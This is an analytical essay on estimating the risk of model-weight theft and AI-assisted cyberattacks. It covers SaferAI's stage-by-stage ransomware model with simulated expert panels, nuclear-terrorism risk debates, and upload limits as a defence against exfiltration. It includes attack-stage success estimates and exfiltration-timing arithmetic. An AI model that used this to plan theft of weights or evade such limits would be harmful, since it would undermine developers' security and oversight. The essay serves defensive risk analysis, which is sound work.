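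For each scenario, the researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They calculate that probability from the stages of an attempt.

### Tactics instead of attack trees

Murray and colleagues considered drawing an attack tree for a typical network in each scenario but decided against it. One network cannot represent a whole class of targets, and data on any particular setup are sparse. A full tree might also need more estimates than experts could supply, especially if many of the estimates depended on one another. Experts in the study rated each factor for five levels of AI capability, so a tree with 30 leaves would have required 150 estimates from each expert.

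The researchers instead took their stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. It has 14 tactics, which are objectives such as initial access, lateral movement (spreading to other machines) and exfiltration. For each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving it.

Attackers can skip tactics, repeat them or change their order, so the catalog does not provide a fixed sequence. Murray and colleagues kept a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack. They also tried not to count the same obstacle twice. In their ransomware scenario, for example, they left out defense evasion because attackers must avoid detection throughout, and the estimates for other stages already reflect that.

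The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), discusses how finely to divide an attack. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show which stage holds attackers back, but they leave out possibilities that a broad judgment can include. Experts who rate narrow parts may also each imagine a different method, so their combined estimates may not describe a coherent attack.

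The model's rule is to stop dividing an attack into smaller steps when choosing those steps would add more error than letting experts consider all the possibilities at once. This usually happens when data exist on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out. Experts therefore make a small holistic judgment at each stage of the finished model.

### Combining the estimates

When a tactic includes several techniques, the researchers combine them with one of three rules. Suppose an attacker knows two independent ways to get data out of a network, one with a 50 percent chance of working and the other with a 30 percent chance.

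| Rule | When it applies | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 15% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 65% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 50% if the attacker picks the better one, 40% if the choice is random |

CHOICE suits exfiltration because trying one method can expose the attacker and rule out the other. OR would overrate the attacker in that case.

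Analysts normally add a "leak" term to an OR node to allow for causes they have not listed. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have not included every path but set this term to zero for simplicity. A 10 percent leak would raise the OR result in the table from 65 to 68.5 percent.

The whole scenario forms a Bayesian network. The AI's score on a benchmark, expressed as the hardest task it can solve, is at the top, and the other factors depend on that score. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards).

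For each factor, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and combined them by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each time, a program picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Drawing all the values from one expert preserves that expert's tendency to rate attackers high or low throughout.

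The results can differ greatly from the product of the most likely values for each stage. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of late 2025, those values multiply to 11 percent for the technical stages, or 3.7 percent if the victim must also pay. In 100,000 samples, the most common result was 1.6 percent, and 90 percent of the results lay between 0.4 and 15 percent. Some stages had long tails of low values. The most likely success rate for initial access was 66 percent, but the estimates went down to 18 percent and below. With this many stages, most samples include at least one low value.

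### Conditioning only on the previous stage

The chain rule requires the probability of each stage given success at all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume success only at the previous stage. They argue that the two conditions are equivalent because an attack fails if any stage fails.

That reason is not sufficient, because the shortcut can fail if attackers can complete a later stage after failing an earlier one. It is safe if completing a stage requires completing all the earlier ones, since success at the third stage then implies success at the first and second.

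Suppose 100 operations need privilege escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration, in that order. Fifty escalate their privileges. Eighty spread to other machines, 40 of them with the higher privileges and 40 without. Exfiltration works for 30 of the 40 that do both and for none of the others, so 30 of the 100 operations succeed.

- Full conditioning: 0.5 × 0.8 × 30/40 = 30 percent
- Previous stage only: 0.5 × 0.8 × 30/80 = 15 percent

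The shortcut halves the answer because it includes operations that have already failed a required stage. In the SaferAI study the effect was probably small, since the written reasons for the estimates often assume success at more than just the previous stage. The estimate for collecting data, for example, assumes that the attacker became an administrator several stages earlier. A panel can avoid the problem without extra work by asking for the chance of success given that the attacker has completed every earlier stage.

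### The ransomware scenario

In the scenario Murray and colleagues set out in full, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million attacks a business with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. The table gives the estimates for a gang without useful AI. Finding a target and preparing tools are also stages, but the researchers set both at 100 percent.

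| Stage | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 25% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Execution (running the gang's code) | 20% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Privilege escalation | 25% | 70% | 90% | 21% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 70% | 85% | 95% | 18% |
| Lateral movement | 50% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Collection (gathering the data) | 75% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
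| Command and control (directing the attack from outside) | 80% | 90% | 100% | 9.4% |
| Exfiltration | 70% | 85% | 90% | 8.0% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 60% | 80% | 90% | 6.4% |
| Victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% | 1.9% |

The researchers put the probability of success at 6.4 percent and count payment as part of the damage. A data theft would end at exfiltration, so its probability would be 8 percent, though a business of this size is a much easier target than a frontier AI developer.

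The result is very sensitive to the estimates. Adding five percentage points to each of the nine technical stages raises it from 6.4 percent to almost 12 percent. Multiplying all the low values gives 0.1 percent and multiplying all the high values gives 43 percent, although the stages are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. The choice of rule for combining the stages matters even more. Rating the attack by its hardest technical stage would give 50 percent, which is a 3 on RAND's scale, while the product is a 1.

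The researchers derived these figures from incident reports, industry statistics and their own judgment, and one outside expert reviewed them. To test whether such a reviewer would simply accept what he was given, Murray and colleagues sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is a good sign, but he could still have missed subtler errors.

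### The work of collecting estimates

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. They worked only on the ransomware scenario. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, rating ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, so one round required 200 numbers from every expert. There were two rounds, with a moderated online discussion in between. According to the method paper, one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

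To limit the questions to 50, the researchers left out every stage with at least an 85 percent baseline chance of success. These were discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Although each stage is likely to succeed on its own, a gang gets through all four only 59 percent of the time. An AI that guaranteed success at all four would multiply the attack's chance of success by 1.7, but the model's estimate would not change.

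Even a single stage is hard to rate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They invited 20 experts to a two-hour workshop about one stage, a criminal group's creation of malware, and seven answered every question. The estimates rose from a baseline of 25 percent to 30 to 35 percent with the AI of the time, and to 40 to 65 percent with an AI that could solve essentially all of Cybench. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded answers from two people who had misunderstood the question.

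### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated the experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. The prompts gave the model the baseline figures and led it through reasoning steps. It made one round of estimates because a second had not noticeably improved them in early trials. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

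The researchers ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine people. The simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of a ransom, were up to 70 percent lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Because the factors multiply, halving each of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage would alone reduce the total to an eighth.

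The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it seems. Both groups started from the same baseline figures, and a stage that already succeeds 80 percent of the time can rise by only 20 percentage points. Small differences also compound, so if six probabilities are each 6 percent lower, their product is 31 percent lower. Nobody knows the true values, so both groups could be wrong in the same way.

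The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the people did, perhaps because one language model played all five. They sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although, according to the prompt, it could also solve all the easier ones. People also made odd estimates, including one who gave a figure a third as high as the baseline and another who gave the same answer for every level of AI.

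### The espionage scenario

The scenario closest to weight theft also has an attacker trying to get valuable files out of a well-defended organization. In it, an elite state unit (OC5) steals design files, source code and project schedules from a large aerospace and weapons contractor, using malware that keeps rewriting parts of itself.

With the AI of late 2025, the estimated total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage. In the espionage scenario, the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage all went down, and these small reductions compounded into a large one.

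Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the researchers calculated the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for the number of attempts has a best guess of 10 and a range of 1 to 50, which gives an average of 15.2. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls by a third, to 10.

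The first explanation is also weak as a forecast, because a leading state's agency could stop using any tool that made its operations worse. The simulated experts acknowledged that such an attacker could limit the problem. The fall in risk therefore probably reflects the method more than any real effect of AI on espionage. No group of human experts estimated the effect of AI in this scenario, so the simulated result can't be compared with a human one.

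### No holistic estimate for comparison

Murray and colleagues report no holistic estimate of an attack's chance of success, so the study can't show whether the nine experts would have given the ransomware attack a similar probability if they had judged it as a whole. Five more questions, one for each level of AI, would have provided that comparison.

The researchers checked the total against reported ransom payments. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success, would cause $102 million in damage a year. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms. If everyone in the ransomware business earned at that rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year, which is not far from the $813 million that the research company Chainalysis reported for 2024. But this tests all the factors together and can't confirm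 each one, since half the chance of success and twice as many attempts would give the same total.

Records of past attacks provide a more direct but inconclusive check on the model, which implies about 13 successful attacks per gang each year. From data on LockBit and other ransomware services, Murray and colleagues derive three or four successes per person, or about 35 for a gang of ten, which would make the model's figure too low. But some of those data count "affiliates", a term the researchers use elsewhere for a whole gang. If an affiliate is a gang, the records suggest only three to six successes per gang each year, and the model's figure is too high.

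### Limits and disagreements

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and describe several simplifications in their model. Each stage either succeeds or fails, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who gets in unnoticed. The model also follows only one path, with no alternatives if the attacker gets stuck.

Repeated tactics are another difficulty. An attacker may need to move between machines several times, but experts give a single probability for all the moves together. If each of three moves had an independent 65 percent chance, all three would succeed 27 percent of the time. If a method that worked once always worked again, the probability would be 65 percent. Experts have to weigh these possibilities in their heads, which decomposition is supposed to spare them.

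The researchers' main argument for publishing uncertain numbers is that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is harder with words such as "significantly". The discussion between the two rounds supports this. Estimates for lateral movement varied widely, partly because an attacker can spread by exploiting flaws or by deceiving people, and AI might help more with one than the other. On ransom payments, the experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating. Further research could settle such questions. Holistic probabilities would have shown how much the experts disagreed, but not about which stage.

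The width of an expert's range was a less reliable guide to whether to doubt their estimate. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts.

### AI since the study

The study's "state of the art" is the AI of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted and OpenAI's o3 found 12.5 percent of the flaws in BountyBench. This reference level was low even for late 2025. The hardest flaw o3 found ranked 41st of 47 in difficulty, but the researchers' conversion rule placed o3 at 14th because it had missed many easier flaws. The researchers also note that BountyBench's public results did not yet include newer models.

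AI has since moved far beyond that level. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed AISI's Zero Energy range in every finished run. That result doesn't convert to the study's scale, but the study's estimates for an AI that masters both benchmarks are now probably more relevant than those for the AI of 2025. At that higher level, the simulated experts' most common figure for the ransomware attack's success rises from 1.6 to 4.4 percent.

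## Do stage estimates hold when the thief can change plan?

A chain of stage probabilities describes an attacker who follows one route until it succeeds or fails. A real thief can choose the easiest of several routes, watch the defenses and try again after a failure. Known weight thefts are too few to show how much this matters, but analysts of nuclear and biological terrorism have argued about the same problem for two decades. They also rate rare attacks by secretive adversaries who adapt.

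### One in a million or 29 percent?

The political scientist John Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, called terrorists' chance of getting an atomic bomb "vanishingly small". He counted about 20 tasks that a group would have to complete. With even odds at each, it would complete all of them about one time in a million (0.5²⁰). With a one-in-three chance at each, it would do so about one time in three billion. Michael Levi, who also wrote a book on nuclear terrorism, made a more generous calculation, with ten obstacles and an 80 percent chance of overcoming each, which gives an 11 percent chance of overcoming them all.

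Matthew Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) uses far fewer steps. In its numerical example, a group can get a nuclear weapon, or the material to make one, in four ways.

| Way of getting the material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
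| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The last column adds up to a 20 percent chance of getting the material. Bunn then gives the group a 40 percent chance of turning the material into a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it, so an attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of success. With two capable groups, each 30 percent likely to make an attempt in a given year, the risk of an attack is 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years. Bunn describes these inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own.

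In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, the US senator Richard Lugar (2005) collected holistic estimates from experts on national security and the spread of weapons. He sent a questionnaire to 132 of them, and 85 replied. In one question, he asked for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world in the next ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of 29.2 percent and a median of 20 percent.

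Bunn attributes the match between his result and Lugar's average to chance. The two figures also measure different things, because Lugar's question included attacks by governments, although 79 percent of the experts thought terrorists were more likely than governments to carry out an attack. The experts' holistic answers were at least consistent across time periods, since their average for the next five years was 16.4 percent, which at a constant rate implies 30 percent over ten.

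Other holistic estimates were further apart. A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2007) thought the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of 20 percent for the next year alone was about ten times too high.

No nuclear attack happened in the ten years after Bunn's article, but this does little to settle his disagreement with Mueller. A decade without an attack had a 71 percent chance under Bunn's model and was almost certain under Mueller's odds. The absence of an attack is stronger evidence against Garwin's figure, which implies only an 11 percent chance of such a decade if the same risk applied every year.

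### Where the gap comes from

Bunn's chance of success per attempt is almost 60,000 times Mueller's with even odds at each step, because Mueller counts 20 steps and Bunn counts three. Bunn's steps are harder for the terrorists on average, with chances of 20, 40 and 70 percent, equivalent to 38 percent each, compared with Mueller's 50 percent. To get Bunn's 5.6 percent from 20 steps, a group would need about an 87 percent chance at each.

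This is the multiple-stage fallacy again, because Mueller divides the work into smaller steps without raising the odds of each one. Bunn gives a group a 40 percent chance of building a bomb from stolen material. Splitting that step into eight tasks with even odds each would lower the chance to 0.4 percent.

Mueller's calculation also gives a group the same odds at the twentieth task as at the first, which leaves out the filtering seen earlier with strong and weak attackers. Suppose one group in ten has a 90 percent chance at every task and the others have about 46 percent, so that the average at each task is still 50 percent. The capable groups would complete all 20 tasks 12 percent of the time, and a group picked at random would have a 1.2 percent chance, more than 12,000 times Mueller's one in a million.

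The number of attempts explains much less. Bunn expects six attempts in ten years, which raises the risk from 5.6 percent for one attempt to 29 percent for all six. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of success, six would have only a six in a million chance. Bunn's rate of attempts may also be too high. The three to six known attempts in the previous 15 years imply a rate of 10 to 20 percent a year for each group, but Bunn uses 30 percent because he assumes that others went undetected. At a yearly rate of 15 percent, the ten-year risk would be 16 percent.

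Bunn writes that terrorists will presumably choose the method they think most likely to work, but his example spreads their attempts over all four methods. If every group instead chose theft with an insider's help, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to 41 percent. The attacker's choice of method therefore matters in this dispute, but far less than the number of steps and the odds at each.

### Chance events or choices?

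In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from terrorists using each one. It used an event tree, a diagram that starts with the decision to attack and branches at each later stage. The tree had 17 stages, and experts supplied the probability of each branch, including the probabilities that the attacker would choose particular targets.

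In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticized this approach in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The committee pointed out that attackers make the decision at 12 of the 17 stages, but the tree treats every decision as a chance event. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more effective than they had thought, the tree's probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The committee argued that such probabilities should be outputs of the analysis instead of inputs, and recommended modeling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe the country's defenses and pursue their own goals.

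The National Academies committee also found mistakes in how the department handled repeated attacks. If a group has carried out one attack and has a probability λ of evading the authorities each time it tries another, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), or 10 attacks when λ is 0.9. The department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, its analysts presented a new formula that gave 91. Even the correct formula assumes that λ never changes, but the committee expected every probability in the tree to change after a detected attack.

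Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They agreed that adaptive adversaries are a major challenge and suggested game theory as an additional tool, but held that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", for terrorism as much as for earthquakes or machine failures. A 30 percent chance that a thief will recruit an insider can express an analyst's uncertainty about a decision the thief has already made, and need not mean that the thief decides at random.

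Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers act on what they know, which may be more than the analyst knows. In their example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has 60 percent, and the attacker has the resources for only one. An attacker with no further information chooses B. But one who can find out beforehand whether B will work chooses it 60 percent of the time and otherwise chooses A. A defender who prepares only for B then saves fewer lives on average than one who divides the budget between the two.

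Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way, as another of Brown and Cox's invented examples shows.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both kinds of attacker, but A looks easier in the totals, only because elite attackers made most of the attempts at it. A defender who has only the totals would therefore protect against A. If better defenses against A push elite attackers toward B, a larger share of attacks will succeed.

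Ezell and colleagues' position is sound when probabilities describe how likely an attack is, given what we know now. Brown and Cox's objection is strongest when someone uses the same probabilities to choose a defense, because the attacker may respond to that defense.

### Two routes, one of them hardened

The critics suggest three ways to repair a stage-by-stage rating. A panel can assume the attacker takes the best available route, model the attacker's choice explicitly, or rate a whole campaign instead of one attempt.

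In an invented example, a thief can steal the weights by two routes. The network route has four stages with conditional chances of success of 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent, which multiply to about 30 percent. The route through a recruited insider has chances of 40, 90, 80 and 70 percent, which multiply to about 20 percent. The developer then hardens the network route, cutting the chance of exfiltration, its last stage, from 60 to 10 percent. This lowers the chance for the whole network route to about 5 percent and leaves the insider route at about 20 percent.

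| What the panel assumes | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| The thief always uses the network route | 30% | 5% |
| The thief takes the best route | 30% | 20% |
| The thief chooses the network route 70% of the time | 27% | 9.5% |
| The thief learns in advance which routes will work | 44% | 24% |
| The thief acts only with at least a 25% chance | 30% | 0% |
| The thief makes four independent attempts by the best route | 76% | 59% |
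| The same, but each failure halves later chances on both routes | 47% | 33% |

If the thief's route is fixed, the new defense seems to cut the risk to a sixth of its earlier level. If the thief can switch routes, the defense cuts it only to two thirds, and further work on the network route would not reduce the risk any further until the developer also made the insider route harder. Bunn similarly argues that the nuclear material sites with the weakest security account for most of the risk of theft, because thieves are more likely to choose them and to succeed there.

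Using the estimate for the best route is the simplest repair because it needs no new estimates. It is also cautious because it assumes that the thief knows which route is best, while a thief who has not noticed the new defense may still try the network. But it can underrate a thief who investigates well. In the table, if the two routes are independent, learning in advance which routes will work raises the chance of success before hardening to 44 percent, because the thief then fails only if neither route would have worked.

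One way to model the thief's choice is to have a panel assign each route a share of attempts, as Bunn does. But the 9.5 percent in the table is correct only if thieves choose the network as often after the developer hardens it as they did before. If 90 percent of them switched to the insider route, the risk would be 18.5 percent. The committee's objection therefore applies to shares of attempts too, since experts have to guess them in advance and revise them whenever the defenses change.

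Alternatively, a panel could state how the thief decides and derive the thief's choice from that. It could use the minimum acceptable chance of success, which Gomez and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate. If the thief requires 25 percent, hardening one route prevents the theft altogether, a possibility that the best-route rule leaves out. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. If the thief would accept 15 percent, the risk after hardening is 20 percent.

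A campaign rating is closest to what a developer wants to know about a state that can keep trying for years. It also requires the most assumptions, including how many attempts the thief will make and how much each side learns from each failure. Defenders may close the gap that an attempt revealed, but thieves may also improve. Bunn warns that adversaries may respond to better security by recruiting more people and developing more sophisticated tactics.

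Analysts also have to keep chances per attempt separate from chances per year. Bunn calculates that removing a fifth of the terrorist groups and reducing the others' chance of success by 40 percent would lower the ten-year risk from 29 to 9.4 percent. But he applies the 40 percent reduction to the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent chance per attempt. With the correct figure, the ten-year risk would fall only to 15 percent.

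An error in the starting figure matters more over a long campaign. An NDU Press article (2018) shows how a 10 percent yearly chance of nuclear terrorism becomes a near certainty over 50 years. At 1 percent a year, the chance over the same period would be 39 percent. Both calculations assume that the yearly risk stays the same for all 50 years, whatever attackers and defenders do.

### Criticisms that also apply to holistic ratings

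A holistic rating avoids the compounding that produced Mueller's one-in-a-million figure because it does not multiply stage estimates. An expert who rates a company as a whole can also allow for a thief who switches routes. But a rating of a single route, whether holistic or multiplied from its stages, does not cover what the thief does when that route closes.

The objection about information applies to both methods. If a thief knows of a weakness that the panel does not, the panel will miss it whether it gives one number or four. Brown and Cox also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict the actions of foreign governments and fighters no better than random guessing. If that is right, a holistic forecast of whether and how a thief will attack deserves no more trust than an expert's estimate for a branch of an event tree.

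Misleading records are a particular problem for holistic ratings based on past cases. The earlier security tester's 15 successes in 50 exercises, for example, reflect the routes testers chose against the defenses of the time. Once a company hardens the most popular route, the tester has to guess how many of those 15 exercises would have succeeded by another route. With stage estimates, a panel can at least change the figure for exfiltration and recalculate.

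Attackers can also read ratings and act on them. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who avoids the attack that the defender's analysis ranks as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. They also describe one who attempts the attack ranked most likely to succeed. RAND's scores and benchmarks are public, so a capable thief could learn that defenses against side-channel attacks first appear at SL4 and look for a developer that has stopped at SL3. A published holistic rating of the same attacks would give the thief the same hint.

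It is harder to tell whether a holistic rating allows for a change of plan. Bunn's critics can see that he fixed the share of attempts for each way of getting the material, and can recalculate the risk with different shares. Readers can't tell from Lugar's average of 29.2 percent how many attempts the experts expected, or whether they thought a group would try another way after failing.

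## How could a panel use both methods?

A panel can ask each expert for both a holistic rating and stage estimates. It then has to decide whether to combine the stage estimates by the experts' judgment or with a formula. Psychologists have compared these two ways of combining information since the 1940s, mostly in medicine, hiring and university admissions.

### Formulas against experts

In *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn studied three pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer then usually fatal. The pathologists rated nine features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining their feature ratings did to some extent, which means the pathologists had noticed useful signs but combined them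 badly. Einhorn could find good weights for the formula only because he knew how long each patient had survived.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted how well employees or students would do. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

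| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

In many of the studies, the experts had more information about the candidates than the formulas used. They still did worse, although the formulas' lead disappeared for two outcomes under the strictest correction for fitting chance patterns. There were exceptions, such as a sample of 38 students in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

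Experts do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. They give the same information more weight for one candidate than for another, and these adjustments usually make their predictions worse. According to Kuncel and colleagues, a formula built from an expert's own past judgments predicts better than the expert does. Miller and colleagues built a similar formula from the rankings of GCHQ's experts, but they had no outcome data to test whether it outperformed the experts. The exact weights seem to matter little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even formulas with random weights outperform real judges.

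In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), people rated colleges and job applicants both as a whole and one characteristic at a time, and also chose between pairs of options. The combined separate ratings matched these choices better than the holistic ratings did when people rated 10 options, but not when they rated 60. The study tested consistency with people's own preferences, which provides little evidence about accuracy.

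Participants preferred the holistic method in all three experiments. Arkes and colleagues tested one possible reason, that an overall rating makes it easier to let in appealing but illegitimate considerations. A developer's head of security who wants a reassuring result could likewise let that wish influence an overall rating of a theft route.

### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, proposed the mediating assessments protocol. They drew on research into job interviews, in which interviewers usually gather impressions and then reach a single verdict. Under the protocol, a group decides in advance which aspects of an option matter, and people rate each aspect independently, using facts. The group judges the option as a whole only after these ratings are complete. Kahneman told an interviewer that one essential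 purpose was "to delay intuition", the NZ Herald reported.

*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a text from the book *Noise*, describes the protocol's main aim as reducing noise, or random variation in judgments. The protocol could therefore help where experts disagree, as they did over RAND's OC4 and OC5 attackers. It offers less protection against errors the whole panel shares, such as those caused by ignorance of a state's secret methods.

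The protocol leaves the last step to judgment, whereas the hiring studies support using a formula. A panel rating theft routes can use both. It can multiply the conditional stage estimates, following the chain rule, so nobody needs to weigh them intuitively. But the product covers only the listed stages, so the panel can also use an overall judgment to look for a detour or a second way in that the list omits.

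### From job applicants to weight theft

The hiring results carry over better to ranking routes than to estimating their probabilities. A correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher outcomes. If a formula gave every theft half its true probability, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the true figures. But RAND's security levels depend on whether a probability is above 20 percent, so estimating a 30 percent chance as 15 percent would change the requirement.

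Hiring formulas also often use test scores and grades, which exist before anyone judges the candidate, whereas stage estimates for weight theft are mostly judgments. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, warn that recombining estimates magnifies any systematic error in them. They compare consistent but wrong judgments to a meter rule that is 99 centimeters long.

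Supporters of holistic judgment argue that experts, unlike a formula, can adapt when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that jobs change slowly and that a formula keeps most of its predictive power unless a factor that used to improve performance begins to harm it. This reply is weaker for weight theft, because a formula fitted to earlier attacks would miss a change in the defenses.

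Experts also need feedback to learn to judge probabilities. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report that American weather forecasters, who get regular feedback, have outperformed statistical methods for some kinds of weather. They contrast the forecasters with blackjack dealers, who saw thousands of hands a week but judged how often certain hands occur no better than other people did, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention. Experts on weight theft get hardly any feedback. In such fields, Wright, Bolger and Rowe advise at least making the estimates consistent with one another and letting people divide the problem as they prefer. A panel needs everyone to use the same stages to compare their estimates, but the experts can help choose those stages before they give any numbers.

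### Which ratings to break down

Rating RAND's 38 vectors for each of five attacker classes takes 190 holistic ratings. If a panel turned every vector into a four-stage route, each expert would have to make 760 estimates, which would take about 25 hours at two minutes each. Asking for a low, a best and a high value would raise the total to 2,280 numbers, and a second round would double it to 4,560. SaferAI had difficulty recruiting experts for a study that asked for 50 estimates per round.

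Breaking attacks into steps usually wouldn't change which defenses a developer needs. Suppose experts agree that an attack has about a 60 percent chance of success, and that breaking it down might move the estimate by 15 points. The attack would still be far above RAND's 20 percent threshold, so the developer would need the same defense at the same level. If the estimate were 25 percent, the same shift could bring it below the threshold and remove the requirement.

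A panel could focus on the scores next to the threshold, which are the most likely to change a requirement. For each vector, these are the first score above 1 and the score for the next weaker class. Twenty-eight vectors have both, and the other ten have only the first because they already score above 1 for amateurs, which makes 66 scores in all. A panel short of time could begin with the 28 vectors whose first score above 1 is exactly 2.

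| Ratings to break down | Number of ratings | Stage estimates per expert |
|---|---|---|
| All | 190 | 760 |
| Those on either side of the threshold | 66 | 264 |
| First score above 1 is exactly 2 | 28 | 112 |
| The same, for OC4 and OC5 only | 6 | 24 |

A sensible rule is to break down a rating only if the experts disagree about it or a plausible change to it would alter a security requirement. The six ratings in the last row probably meet both conditions, because the experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5.

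One weakness of the rule is that experts can agree on a badly wrong figure, as people did about car accidents in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment. A panel should therefore also break down a few undisputed ratings chosen at random. Breaking down ten would add 40 estimates per expert. If the two methods often differed widely in that sample, the panel would have reason to examine more of the undisputed ratings.

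### A stage that measurements can bound

Breaking a rating into stages is most useful when there is hard evidence about one of them. For large models, exfiltration can be such a stage, because a developer can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He gave a roughly 60 percent chance that restricting uploads and compressing the model's answers would be a useful defense even without strong guarantees.

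Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it, whatever method they used. A limit on outgoing data also applies to the model's answers to customers, so the researchers studied how far a developer could compress those answers. Their best lossless method reduced chatbot text to about 9 percent of its original size, which would allow a much tighter limit.

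Without such compression, a limit may delay a thief only briefly. A related post, *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also a terabyte. A limit just high enough for the text would therefore let a thief take the model in about a day. One reader thought both figures could be anywhere from one to ten terabytes, counting the text per data center. Another pointed out that a thief who used the whole allowance would block every customer's answers, which staff would surely notice.

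For a rating, the useful figure is the shortest possible time for the theft:

minimum time = size of the smallest usable copy ÷ outbound limit

The size should be that of a compressed copy, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could make the weights much smaller before sending them.

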